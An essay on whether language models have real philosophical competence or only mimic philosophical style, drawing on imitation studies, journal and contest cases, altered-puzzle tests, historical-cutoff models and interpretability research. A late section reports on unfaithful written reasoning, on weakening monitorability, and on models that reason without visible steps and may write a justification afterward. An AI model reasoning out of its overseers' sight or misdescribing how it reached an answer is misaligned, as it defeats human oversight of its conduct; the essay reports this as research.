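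| Participants | Number | Correct guesses | Rating of Dennett's answers | Rating of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Online participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected the experts to be right at least 80% of the time. Most of the experts had read more than a thousand pages of Dennett, but they did hardly better than the blog readers, nearly half of whom had PhDs in philosophy. The online participants did about as well as if they had guessed.

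Being right half the time sounds like tossing a coin, but it is harder to pick one answer out of five. For a rough estimate, suppose that people choose answers in proportion to how convincing they find them, and that each of the model's answers has a weight of 1 and Dennett's has a weight of w. The experts' score then gives

w / (w + 4) = 0.51

so w is about 4.2. Against only one of the model's answers, an expert would pick Dennett's with a probability of w / (w + 1), or about 81%. The experts could usually tell the difference, then, but every question gave them four chances to go wrong.

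### What the experts recognized

The experts did best on the two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, which 80% and 76% of them answered correctly. Dennett called the two men "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model used their surnames. On the other eight questions the experts averaged 44%.

Someone can spot "Dave" without learning whether the argument is good. The task was to find Dennett's answer, which needn't be the best one. A sound argument would look fake if Dennett would never make it, and a weak one in his usual manner would look real. So when an expert mistakes the model's answer for Dennett's, this is mainly evidence that the model can imitate his style.

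On the question about free will, more experts picked a model's answer that made no argument than picked Dennett's own reply. Dennett briefly argues that you have free will because you can ask for reasons and consider whether they are persuasive, and that you would hate to lose that kind of freedom. Eight of the 25 experts chose his reply. Eleven chose an answer in which the model called the question huge and complex, said that there were different types of freedom, and mentioned not being physically constrained as an example. The model's answer draws no conclusion from this distinction. Dennett was a prominent defender of the view that free will is compatible with physical forces determining everything we do, and people who hold this view often start by distinguishing kinds of freedom. The experts therefore had a reason to think the answer was his, though not to think it was good. Dennett's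 reply was only 40 words long and the researchers cut the model's to match, so the cut may have removed an argument.

The model had also learned some of Dennett's opinions, not only his vocabulary. Asked whether a robot could have beliefs, Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none, because they aren't autonomous agents. Only five experts chose that answer. Eleven chose an answer from the model, that some existing robots already have beliefs. Some experts thought Dennett's answer was in tension with his early work, and Dennett later wished he had added a sentence, because he did regard chess computers as very limited agents. The model's answer fitted his books better than his own did. But repeating Dennett's opinions is much easier than defending them.

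Other answers were poor. One answer on animal suffering stated that you can't treat a dog badly, and then that you can treat him well or badly. The experts gave it 1.2 out of 5, the joint lowest rating. The other answer with that rating called consciousness one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe and blamed our failure to study it on intimidation. The online participants gave this second answer 3.59, well above their average for Dennett's real answers. People who didn't know the subject could tell that it sounded like philosophy but had little else to judge it by.

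The model wasn't copying passages. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that its answers, 3,240 words in total, shared only 21 strings of six or more words with its training text, and most were stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question". But the model used short phrases from Dennett's works more often than Dennett did in his own new answers. The model's answers contained 124 different five-word strings from those works, or 38 per thousand words, while Dennett's contained 18, or 24 per thousand.

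Schwitzgebel and colleagues treated being mistaken for Dennett as an indirect measure of quality, and by that measure they judged the model's answers to be often very good. But the answers were too short to contain a long argument, and the researchers assumed that experts who could question the model at length would have identified it. They also thought it very unlikely that the model had any philosophical beliefs.

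GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models write entire papers. In *New*, a post about a new series of philosophy volumes, Weinberg (2026) quotes the series' executive editor, Seth Lazar, as saying that AI systems can "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper", that is, produce one in a single attempt. This remark leaves open whether such a paper holds up on closer reading.

### An article written mostly by Claude

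A leading philosophy journal has published at least one paper written mostly by a model. In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* ran an article by Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his part to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected some errors, edited some of the prose and approved the drafts. Claude did the rest. The journal named Goldstein as the author and mentioned Claude in the acknowledgments.

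The article is evidence that Claude can write most of a long philosophical argument that a good journal will print, if an expert directs it. The philosophers who complained in 2024 that models were bland and incurious probably would not have expected this. But Goldstein did the parts that are hardest to judge from outside, including choosing the thesis. Finding a thesis that is both new and defensible is a large part of writing a philosophy paper.

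His corrections may also have mattered more than "some errors" suggests. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an article's argument has 20 steps, that a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a supervisor catches four out of five mistakes, each step is right 99% of the time, and the chance that all 20 steps are right rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. By correcting less than one step per article on average, the supervisor would turn a mostly unreliable writer into a mostly reliable one. To find out what Claude contributed to the argument, a philosopher would need to compare its first draft with the published version and see which steps Goldstein repaired.

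As far as we can tell, the journal also didn't accept the article purely on its merits. Its editors knew how Goldstein had written it. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, reports that the journal published the article partly to start a debate about scholarship, and that its editor in chief, Jason Brennan, called the publication an experiment. An editor who wants a debate has a reason to accept an article that is merely good enough. But knowing that a model wrote an article could also make a reader stricter, so it isn't obvious which way this affected the decision.

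A single success doesn't show how often the method works either. Another philosopher with a different thesis might get nothing usable from the same model. Goldstein's supervision is also hard to copy, because he knows the literature and can recognize a bad step in Claude's argument. Someone who can't do that would get a paper that looked much the same but couldn't tell whether it was sound.

### Disputes over authorship

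Later in August the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Its stated reason was the purpose of journals, not the quality of the article. *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, in Daily Nous, reports the new policy, which Lazar shared as an associate editor. Under the policy, journals have at least two functions, which are to spread new knowledge and to identify talented researchers and give them credentials. According to the policy, there are many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to show who is a talented researcher.

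That reason would apply more strongly to a brilliant article than to a bad one. If referees could always recognize a model's arguments as weak, they could reject the papers that used them, and a publication would still show that its author was talented. A publication loses its value as a credential only if a model can do enough of the work to get a weaker researcher published.

Goldstein, as quoted by Linacre, says in his defense that he wants to discover new and important truths, and that using AI well leads to more of them. Other philosophers reject this view of philosophy. Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, argues that thousands of years of disagreement about free will, knowledge and morality have produced no accumulated body of truths and never will. He compares philosophy to literature, where it matters who is speaking and how. He also thinks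 that a philosopher alone in a room with Claude has missed the point of an activity that began as conversation.

If Kaufman is right, a paper by a model could contain a flawless argument and still lack something that makes philosophy worthwhile. This is an objection to handing philosophy over to models, and people could accept it whatever they think of models' ability to argue. His one claim about ability is that software can't help us understand beauty or obligation because it can't feel or care about anything. That inability might limit a model's judgment about particular cases, but it has less bearing on whether the model can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow.

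One reader, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, replied that philosophy accumulates results even if it never settles on truths. For example, philosophers know which problems each theory of mind faces, and which versions of a theory fail and why. Much of their work is trying objections until one succeeds, or varying a theory to see which objections it escapes. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at this because the main difficulty is the number of combinations. Jimenez-Cordero compares it to how AI has tried standard techniques on open problems in mathematics.

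The comparison works only if there is a way to tell when an objection has succeeded, and philosophy has no proof checker. If a model tries a thousand objections, philosophers have to read them all, and most will probably be bad. Still, Jimenez-Cordero's description of philosophy brings the dispute back to whether a given objection refutes a given theory, which people can check one case at a time.

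### How much philosophy models now write

Goldstein disclosed what he did. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) tried to estimate how much AI-generated text appears in philosophy papers in general. He used MELD, an open-source detector. MELD is a language model fine-tuned on texts of known origin, and it scores each token by how closely the token resembles AI or human writing.

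Noichl collected papers from 2021 onwards from two respected journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and from two large archives where philosophers post their work. He set the threshold for counting text as AI-generated using papers from 2021 and 2022, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and accepted a 1% false-positive rate on them. In a sample of nearly 12,000 published papers, the share of text above the threshold rose after 2022 and reached about 12% in 2026.

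False alarms can't explain much of this. If s is the true share of AI text, t the rate at which the detector catches it, and e the rate at which it wrongly flags human text, the share that it flags is ts + e(1 − s). Setting this equal to f and solving for s gives

s = (f − e) / (t − e)

MELD caught 99.7% of AI texts in its developers' own tests, at a false-positive rate of 1%. With f = 0.12, this gives an s of about 0.11. The main uncertainty is whether those rates still hold for philosophy papers in 2026. A detector may miss text by the newest models, and it may flag more human prose if philosophers who read a lot of AI text start to write like it.

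The 12% in Noichl's chart is a share of text, but Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) reports it as the share of published philosophy that involved some AI assistance. These two shares could be very different. If all papers were the same length, models could account for 12% of the text by writing 12 of every hundred papers from start to finish, or by writing 12% of every paper. In the second case, all of the papers would have involved AI.

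We can't learn much about argument from either version. Noichl counted any text that a model had written, edited or translated, and a philosopher who asks Claude to polish her English or translate her paper from Portuguese may have thought of every argument herself. The estimate does show that a detector can still distinguish models' prose from philosophers' prose, and that a fair amount of models' prose gets past referees, who either don't notice the difference or don't mind it. Noichl began the project because much of what he was reading had a "distinct AI smell". So models haven't fully mastered even the style of philosophy papers, or at least don't use it consistently.

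### What referees can test

Peer review tests arguments. A referee for a philosophy journal usually knows the subject, reads the paper closely and looks for a decisive objection. A careful referee should notice if a model's paper only sounds like an argument. But referees also consider whether a paper is original, important and clear, so a journal might reject a sound argument because it is dull. Philosophers also disagree about arguments, and journal referees seldom get to discuss their disagreements, whereas the raters of Cooper and Oesterheld's dataset did.

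The share of accepted papers that are good also depends on how many bad ones are submitted. Strohmaier (2026), who expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research, writes in *AI for Philosophy* that journals receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers "of dubious quality". If a journal received 100 good papers and 900 bad ones, and its referees accepted 40% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones, it would accept 40 good papers and 18 bad ones, so 69% of the accepted papers would be good. If models then added 5,000 bad papers and the referees' acceptance rates stayed the same, the journal would accept 40 good papers and 118 bad ones, and only 25% would be good.

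These figures are invented, and a real journal would run out of referees and space long before then. But they show why, when a thousand people can each submit a paper by a model and we hear only about the one that gets in, its acceptance would be weak evidence if nobody knew how many others had been rejected.

Authorship can be evidence of a text's quality without being part of that quality. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) argues that readers want evidence about the evidence in front of them. Expert human authorship is a reason to think a text's view worth considering, and would be even if a model had produced exactly the same words. A reader with limited time can't check every argument, so she relies on where it came from. This reason gets weaker the more carefully she reads, because once she has followed every step of an argument, knowing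 who wrote it tells her little more.

Some referees may not be reading carefully. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026) lists AI-written referee reports and a flood of AI-generated journal submissions among the changes philosophers have already seen. If one model writes the paper and another writes the report, acceptance reflects a model's judgment. Models can be too generous as judges, as Claude Opus 4.5 was in judging its own counterexamples.

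### A contest for essays by AI

Philosophers have also started to test AI's philosophical writing deliberately. Weinberg mentions a September 2026 study of AI's philosophical skills and a contest run by Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, Thornley and Goodsell want to gauge what AI can do in philosophy in a way that other philosophers can see for themselves.

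Entrants to the *AI Philosophy Competition* could each submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to write most of each essay, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants had to report how they produced their essays. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Cian Dorr and other well-known philosophers. The best essays will win prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 will reward creative methods. Entries closed on October 31, 2026, and the organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

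The contest avoids several problems with journals. The judges know the essays are AI-written and have no reason to worry about whose career depends on them. They will also see the entries that lose, whereas outsiders rarely hear about papers that journals reject. The results should give a better idea of what models can do when people try hard to get good philosophy out of them.

They will give a worse idea of what models usually do. Suppose that a model writes an excellent essay only 2% of the time. An entrant who generates 100 essays has a chance of

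1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

of getting at least one excellent essay. She still has to recognize it among the 98 or so others, and if she does that by reading them herself, some of the philosophical judgment in her entry is her own. If she has another model choose, and it chooses well, the model deserves the credit. The judges couldn't tell these two cases apart from the essay alone.

Entrants could also pick their own topics. A model might do well on a puzzle in decision theory, where much of the work is close to mathematics, and badly on whether an apology can be sincere if someone is paid to make it. If the winning essays cluster in a few technical fields, that could reflect models' strengths or just the entrants' interests. Because the rules require AI to write most of every essay, the judges won't be comparing the entries with essays by people on the same topics. They can say which entry is best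 and whether they think it deserves publication, but the second judgment depends on each judge's own standard.

Those standards may be changing. Weinberg's *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026) describes a study in which Yibo Meng and three colleagues asked 16 philosophers to assess anonymized answers to philosophical questions, and interviewed them over three years. As the philosophers got to know AI better, they gave it more credit for formal competence and drew a sharper line around what they would call genuinely philosophical thinking.

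A critic could say the philosophers changed their standards after the essays met them. But the philosophers may also have learned something, just as a teacher who reads a hundred well-organized but empty essays learns to stop giving marks for organization. The interviews can't show which happened. It would help if judges wrote down what an essay must do to count as good philosophy before reading any entries, and then kept to it.

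The reports on method may prove more useful than the ranking. If the best essay came from a single prompt asking for a paper on any topic, the model found the thesis, arguments and objections without help. If an entrant rejected forty theses and pointed out the flaw in each draft, the model's role was closer to Claude's in Goldstein's article.

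## How to tell competence from phrasing

Someone who admires a model's essay can't easily tell how much of its appeal comes from the argument and how much from the prose. Experiments can separate the two by changing one and keeping the other the same. The model's verdicts should depend on the reasons if it has learned to argue, and on stock wording and famous examples if it has learned only how philosophers write.

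### Altering a famous case

One test is to take a problem that a model has probably read many times and change a detail so that the usual answer is wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to eleven models, using 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles.

In a classic puzzle, three ants stand on the corners of a triangle. Each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. They avoid a head-on collision only if they all go the same way round, which happens in two of the eight possible cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants walk clockwise, so none can collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models still answered 3/4.

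OpenAI's o3 did best, solving 59.7% of the altered puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles and did worse than people on the altered ones, but they give no figures for either claim. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

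The ants puzzle also isn't entirely fair. In it, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", but nobody can choose at random from one option. One model explained that it read this as picking a random direction, so it may just have corrected an apparent slip. A mistake about lions is harder to excuse. In the traditional riddle, a condemned man is safe in a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. In the altered version, they haven't eaten for three days, and a model still answered that they would be dead or too weak to hurt him.

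Gettier's first case allows two useful changes. In the first, Smith has only a hunch about Jones, so the case no longer refutes the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In the second, the president tells Smith that Smith himself will get the job, and Smith counts the coins in his own pocket, so he does know that the man who will get the job has ten coins. A model that repeats the familiar verdict, that the case refutes the definition, will be wrong about both versions.

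Researchers should pair each original case with a version altered to change the correct verdict, and give credit only if the model gets both right. A model that always gives the usual verdict would get half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs. So would a model that had learned to treat every case containing the names Smith and Jones as a trick.

A failure on this test doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five open models to read each puzzle twice and not to use memorized solutions, among other instructions. The models' scores rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, so they could have solved some of the puzzles they had missed. Passing also becomes weaker evidence of ability over time, because the altered puzzles are public and later models may train on them.

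### Explaining a concept and using it

A model can also repeat a textbook definition without being able to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They were then tested on applying the concepts, which meant classifying examples, writing their own, or editing examples so that they did or didn't fit.

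GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it was asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It also correctly answered that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues explain why this matters with a simple framework. An interpretation f of a concept labels each possible example as right or wrong, and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, which make up a set F. An exam can therefore test people with a small set of questions S, chosen so that

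if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers these questions correctly must understand the concept, but a model might pass the same exam while misunderstanding the concept in a way that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Even when the models had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misclassified about 28% of examples. The paper reports this last rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing would score 1.

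In their framework, Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define a concept can also use it. They give examples of mistakes they think people wouldn't make, but they didn't measure how people did on the tasks. In philosophy, people often have one of these abilities without the other. Most people can tell that Smith doesn't know who will get the job, but hardly anyone can define knowledge. A student may define validity correctly and still accept an invalid syllogism because its conclusion sounds true.

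Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write an example or non-example of a concept, then judge it in a separate conversation. They take contradictions between the two as a sign that the models' concepts are incoherent, not just mistaken. But the models that contradicted themselves least weren't the best at using the concepts. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but failed 52% of the editing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself about 30% of the time and had the lowest failure rates for both writing and editing. So a model can be consistent and often wrong, which is a reason not to rely on consistency alone as a test of argument.

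Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, reject the comparison with fake villages. They think there was something behind GPT-4o's explanation of a rhyme scheme, because the model also identified its own rhyme as bad. In their view, a model's answers come from many mechanisms of uneven quality working at once. The mechanisms that produce an explanation of a rhyme scheme may be separate from the ones that choose the last word of a line. When a person explains a concept well, we can often infer that they will apply it well. We can't infer this about a model, and a bad application doesn't show that the model hasn't learned the concept.

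A model's perfect explanation of why Gettier's case works is weak evidence of competence, because thousands of texts contain that explanation. The model should also have to classify unfamiliar cases, write one in which a belief is justified and true but isn't knowledge, and repair one that doesn't meet those conditions.

### Changing the style or breaking the argument

Researchers can also vary the wording and the argument separately. Take the objection that a professional poker player may be playing a game without having fun. A plain version might be "Poker pros are often miserable at the table, but they're still playing a game." A polished version could talk about necessary conditions and the pre-theoretical concept of a game. A researcher can break either version by making the player enjoy himself. A judge who follows the argument will prefer both sound versions to both broken ones, while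 one who follows style will prefer the polished broken version to the plain sound one.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on falsified definitions of technical terms that still looked right, and 69 of these definitions fooled every model. For example, in one kind of backup system, a standby element starts when a failure occurs in a primary element. The falsified definition left out "in a primary element", so it was incomplete but still grammatical.

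In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. The researchers suggest that models with broad knowledge filled in the missing words and so didn't detect the omission. Sometimes a model's written reasoning mentioned the problem, but the model accepted the definition anyway. A judge who accepts a broken argument may therefore have been impressed by its style or have repaired it without noticing. Researchers could ask the judge to restate the argument before rating it, since a condition that appears only in the restatement would reveal the repair.

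There is also more direct evidence that model judges favor style. GPT-4o usually preferred the math solutions of a chat-trained model to those of a model that was right three times as often. A judge can also pass its preferences on to a model trained on its judgments. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model they trained only on English text from before 1931. To make it better at conversation, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare its answers and trained it to write the kind Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. But a smaller version also came out of this training "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists common on websites, which it is unlikely to have learned from books and newspapers of the 1920s.

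Style can distort a test even when nobody judges the answers. Researchers often test a base model by checking which of several answers it assigns the highest probability. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that models trained mostly on recent text could do worse than chance when tested this way. The answers to some questions were so long that style determined which one was most probable, and the models selected wrong answers that sounded modern.

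Suppose, for example, that the right answer is 60 tokens long and written in old-fashioned prose, which lowers its log-probability by 0.1 nats per token, or 6 nats in total. If its content raises its log-probability by 3 nats, it still ends up 3 nats below the wrong answer. The model then gives the wrong answer about 20 times the probability of the right one, even though it has some ability to tell which is correct. The same could happen if one objection sounded like a journal article and the other like a text message.

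The main weakness of this test is that changing the style can easily change the argument. An editor who simplifies "potentially dangerous" to "dangerous" has strengthened the claim, and may have turned a bad objection to it into a good one. So someone who understands the argument has to check every rewritten version.

### Training without the text

An argument in new words might still resemble something in the training text. To rule this out, researchers could train a model only on text from before an idea existed. For example, they could train it on text from before 1963, when Gettier's paper came out, then give it the definition of knowledge as justified true belief and ask for a counterexample.

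*The Einstein Test* proposes the same kind of test for science. An expert committee would choose a historical breakthrough and give the AI only the knowledge available beforehand. Levine and colleagues mention a similar question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

Nobody seems to have published the Gettier version, but suitable models are starting to appear. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913. They also list other historical models, including a family trained on newspapers with cutoff dates from 1900 to 1963. Those dates are almost ideal for the Gettier test, but the models have only 110 million parameters and are BERT models, which are designed to fill in missing words, not write whole passages.

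The larger historical models are still weak. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test where guessing scores about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%. If TypewriterLM failed to find a counterexample, we would learn almost nothing about whether models can learn to argue without reading Gettier.

Levine and colleagues tried a similar experiment with programming. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in the modern language Python, then gave them 100 tries at each new problem. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, a model had seen a program that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests the model understands inverse functions,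 but with 100 tries it might have found such a small change by luck.

They also trained a "modern twin", a model with the same design, on web text instead of historical text. A twin would help with the Gettier test too. If both models failed, they were probably too weak. If only the modern one succeeded, its training text had helped, but modern text differs from old text in so many ways that it would be unclear which part mattered. For a cleaner comparison, researchers would train both models on the same modern text, but remove everything related to Gettier from one model's copy.

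Later text is hard to keep out of the training data. Some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after World War II leaked into the main version of talkie. Levine and colleagues say such leaks can come from misdated books or old books with modern introductions. The introduction to a recent edition of Plato would be enough to compromise the Gettier test.

Developers look for leaks by measuring how surprising a model finds descriptions of events before and after its end date. Luo and colleagues use the formula

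surprise = (loss in nats) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

which gives the surprise in bits per byte, so that they can compare texts of different lengths. A model that has really read nothing after 1913 should be more surprised by later events. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with an end date of 1840, found that surprise also rose after that year in a model whose training collection contained the test text. So a rise in surprise doesn't prove that no later text got in.

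Old text also contains more of Gettier's idea than we might expect. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a man who believes that the late Prime Minister's last name began with a B because he thinks the late Prime Minister was Balfour. The belief is true, because the late Prime Minister was Campbell-Bannerman, but Russell said it isn't knowledge. To get a counterexample like Gettier's, a model would only have to add that the man has good evidence that Balfour was the late Prime Minister. Even TypewriterLM might have been trained on this book. *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh, 2025) traces Gettier-style epistemology back to earlier debates about philosophy and its methods, and text up to 1962 would contain many of them.

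The prompt can also reveal the answer. Bilder (2025), in *AI Like It's 1930*, proposes that testers of such a model use no information, terms or ideas from after its end date. But a request for a counterexample implies that one exists, even in old-fashioned English. The researchers should therefore also ask about definitions that have no counterexamples, such as that a triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, and check whether the model accepts them.

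An easier substitute is to tell a modern model to ignore everything it learned about the period after a certain year. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies such prompts. They wouldn't work for the Gettier test, because a model that produced a good case might still be using what it had learned from Gettier.

### Looking inside the model

When a model fails one of these tests, its answers rarely show why. Queloz and Beckmann list four ways in which a model can contain a reliable mechanism for a task and still get the task wrong:

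- The case doesn't activate the mechanism.
- The mechanism is active, but the model applies it to a garbled version of the case.
- Other, less reliable mechanisms outweigh it.
- The model has to answer too quickly to finish the computation.

Each of these four failures fits the view that models have abilities they don't reliably use. Researchers can sometimes tell whether a model has such an ability or has learned only style by examining its internal activity. Queloz and Beckmann cite studies that found a mechanism for judging whether a syllogism is valid. It correctly judged some arguments about implausible things, such as apples that are institutions, but mechanisms that respond to plausibility interfered with it. A model that had learned only style would have no mechanism for judging validity. In another study, models failed to balance parentheses until researchers strengthened the reliable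 mechanisms, which raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

The same methods can expose false competence. A version of GPT-2 classified movie reviews well, but it relied partly on the names of actors who usually appeared in positive or negative reviews. Replacing a name often reversed the classification.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an idea by suppressing the internal feature that represents it. In an experiment Queloz and Beckmann describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a pregnant patient's symptoms and suggested asking about visual disturbances, a symptom of preeclampsia. When researchers suppressed the feature for preeclampsia, which the prompt hadn't mentioned, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different illness. In Gettier's case, researchers could suppress the features for Smith's evidence. A model that follows the argument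 should then stop treating the case as a counterexample. If its verdict changes only when they suppress the features for Gettier's name and famous story, the model is probably relying on memory.

An unchanged verdict would be harder to interpret, because the model may use another set of connections when researchers block one. In one study that Queloz and Beckmann cite, researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a set of connections that could perform a task and found several sets with little overlap. Most of this evidence also comes from small models and simple tasks, and nobody has published a map of how a large model judges a philosophical objection.

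A model's written reasoning is much easier to study than its internal computation, but it can be misleading. Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation that the last digit is 5. When asked how it got 95, it describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens. Claude can add and can explain addition, but its explanation doesn't describe how it got the answer.

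Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that article, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the findings, GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any steps, solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. A model that can do this might judge a short counterexample without writing anything, then write a justification for the reader.

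Language models seem to get some of their ability to reason without written steps from pretraining. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) found that base models that predict text better are also better at this kind of reasoning. This fits the view that predicting text teaches reasoning, although the study wasn't about philosophy.

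Researchers can test whether a model uses what it writes. Suppose a model is discussing Gettier's case against defining knowledge as justified true belief. It writes that the company president assured Smith that Jones would get the job, and concludes that the case refutes the definition. Researchers could change the sentence about the president to say that Smith only had a hunch, which would leave his belief unjustified, and have the model continue from there. If it still reaches the same conclusion, the original sentence probably wasn't the reason for it.

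### Four kinds of case

Several of these tests fit into one experiment. Researchers collect cases that philosophers have written about and new cases of similar difficulty, then write each one in philosophical and in plain wording. In every group, half of the cases refute the definition under attack and half don't, so a model that always gives the same verdict gets 50%. The table shows invented scores, in percent, for four models:

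| Model | Familiar, philosophical | Familiar, plain | New, philosophical | New, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 70 | 58 | 52 |
| B | 94 | 92 | 87 | 86 |
| C | 94 | 92 | 56 | 54 |
| D | 93 | 69 | 88 | 66 |

A test that used only familiar cases in philosophical wording couldn't tell these models apart. We can average each model's two scores on familiar cases and subtract the average of its two scores on new ones, then do the same for philosophical and plain wording. Model A loses 27 points on new cases and 15 on plain wording. It does well only when the case is familiar and the wording is philosophical, as we would expect if it had learned only the style.

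Model B's score falls by 6.5 points on new cases and 1.5 points on plain wording, which is strong evidence of competence. The new cases might be harder, though, so people should take the test too. If their scores also fell by about six points, we could learn nothing from Model B's drop on new cases about whether it depends on familiar ones.

Model C loses 38 points on new cases but only 2 on plain wording. It identifies a famous case however the case is worded and reproduces the verdict. It has learned a set of answers rather than a style or the ability to argue.

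Model D's score drops only 4 points on new cases but 23 on plain wording. Phrasing alone can't explain how it got 88% of the new philosophical cases right, because the good and bad cases in each group have the same kind of wording. Model D must be able to judge these cases, but plain wording seems not to trigger that ability. The researchers could confirm this by adding an instruction to check each condition of the definition in turn. If Model D's score on new plain cases rose from 66% to 86% and Model A's stayed near 52%, the instruction would have prompted Model D to use an ability that Model A lacks.

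Small differences would mean nothing. With 100 cases in each group, a score near 90% has a standard error of about

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. Even large differences wouldn't convince someone who thinks that no behavior can show that a model follows a norm.

### Lenient judges and divided experts

The experiment is easy to score if the model only has to say whether a case refutes a definition and experts have settled the answers beforehand. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had known solutions to their puzzles, so their model judge only had to compare each answer with the solution, and it agreed with human graders about 96% of the time. When they used a model to classify the errors in each step of a solution, it agreed with people only 71% of the time.

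If the model has to write its own counterexamples, there is no answer key, and a judge who is more lenient toward philosophical wording can make the model seem to argue better in that style. Suppose half of a model's counterexamples are good in either wording. The judge accepts 90% of the good ones. It also accepts 50% of the bad ones in philosophical wording, but only 20% of the bad ones in plain wording. It will then accept 70% of the philosophical counterexamples and 55% of the plain ones, although the two sets are equally good.

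To correct for this, experts rate a random sample from each group without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample gives s, the share of good counterexamples that the judge accepts, and b, the share of bad ones that it accepts. If the judge accepts a share a of the whole group, the true share of good ones is

g = (a − b) / (s − b)

This is (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.5 for the philosophical wording and (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.5 for the plain wording, so the difference between them disappears.

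The correction works only if the sample resembles the cases researchers apply it to. In the Counterexample Game, the human ratings, mostly of early rounds, imply that Claude Opus 4.5 accepted about 47% of bad counterexamples. That can't have been true of the last rounds, when the model accepted at most 30% of all counterexamples, so the ratings can't correct the later scores. A very lenient judge also makes the result less precise, because s − b is small and dividing by it magnifies any error in a.

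The correction also assumes that experts can say which counterexamples are good, and they often disagree. Suppose that five experts judge 60 cases. They are unanimous on 30, split four to one on 20 and three to two on 10. A model that always sided with the majority would agree with a randomly chosen expert

(30 × 1 + 20 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6) / 60 ≈ 87%

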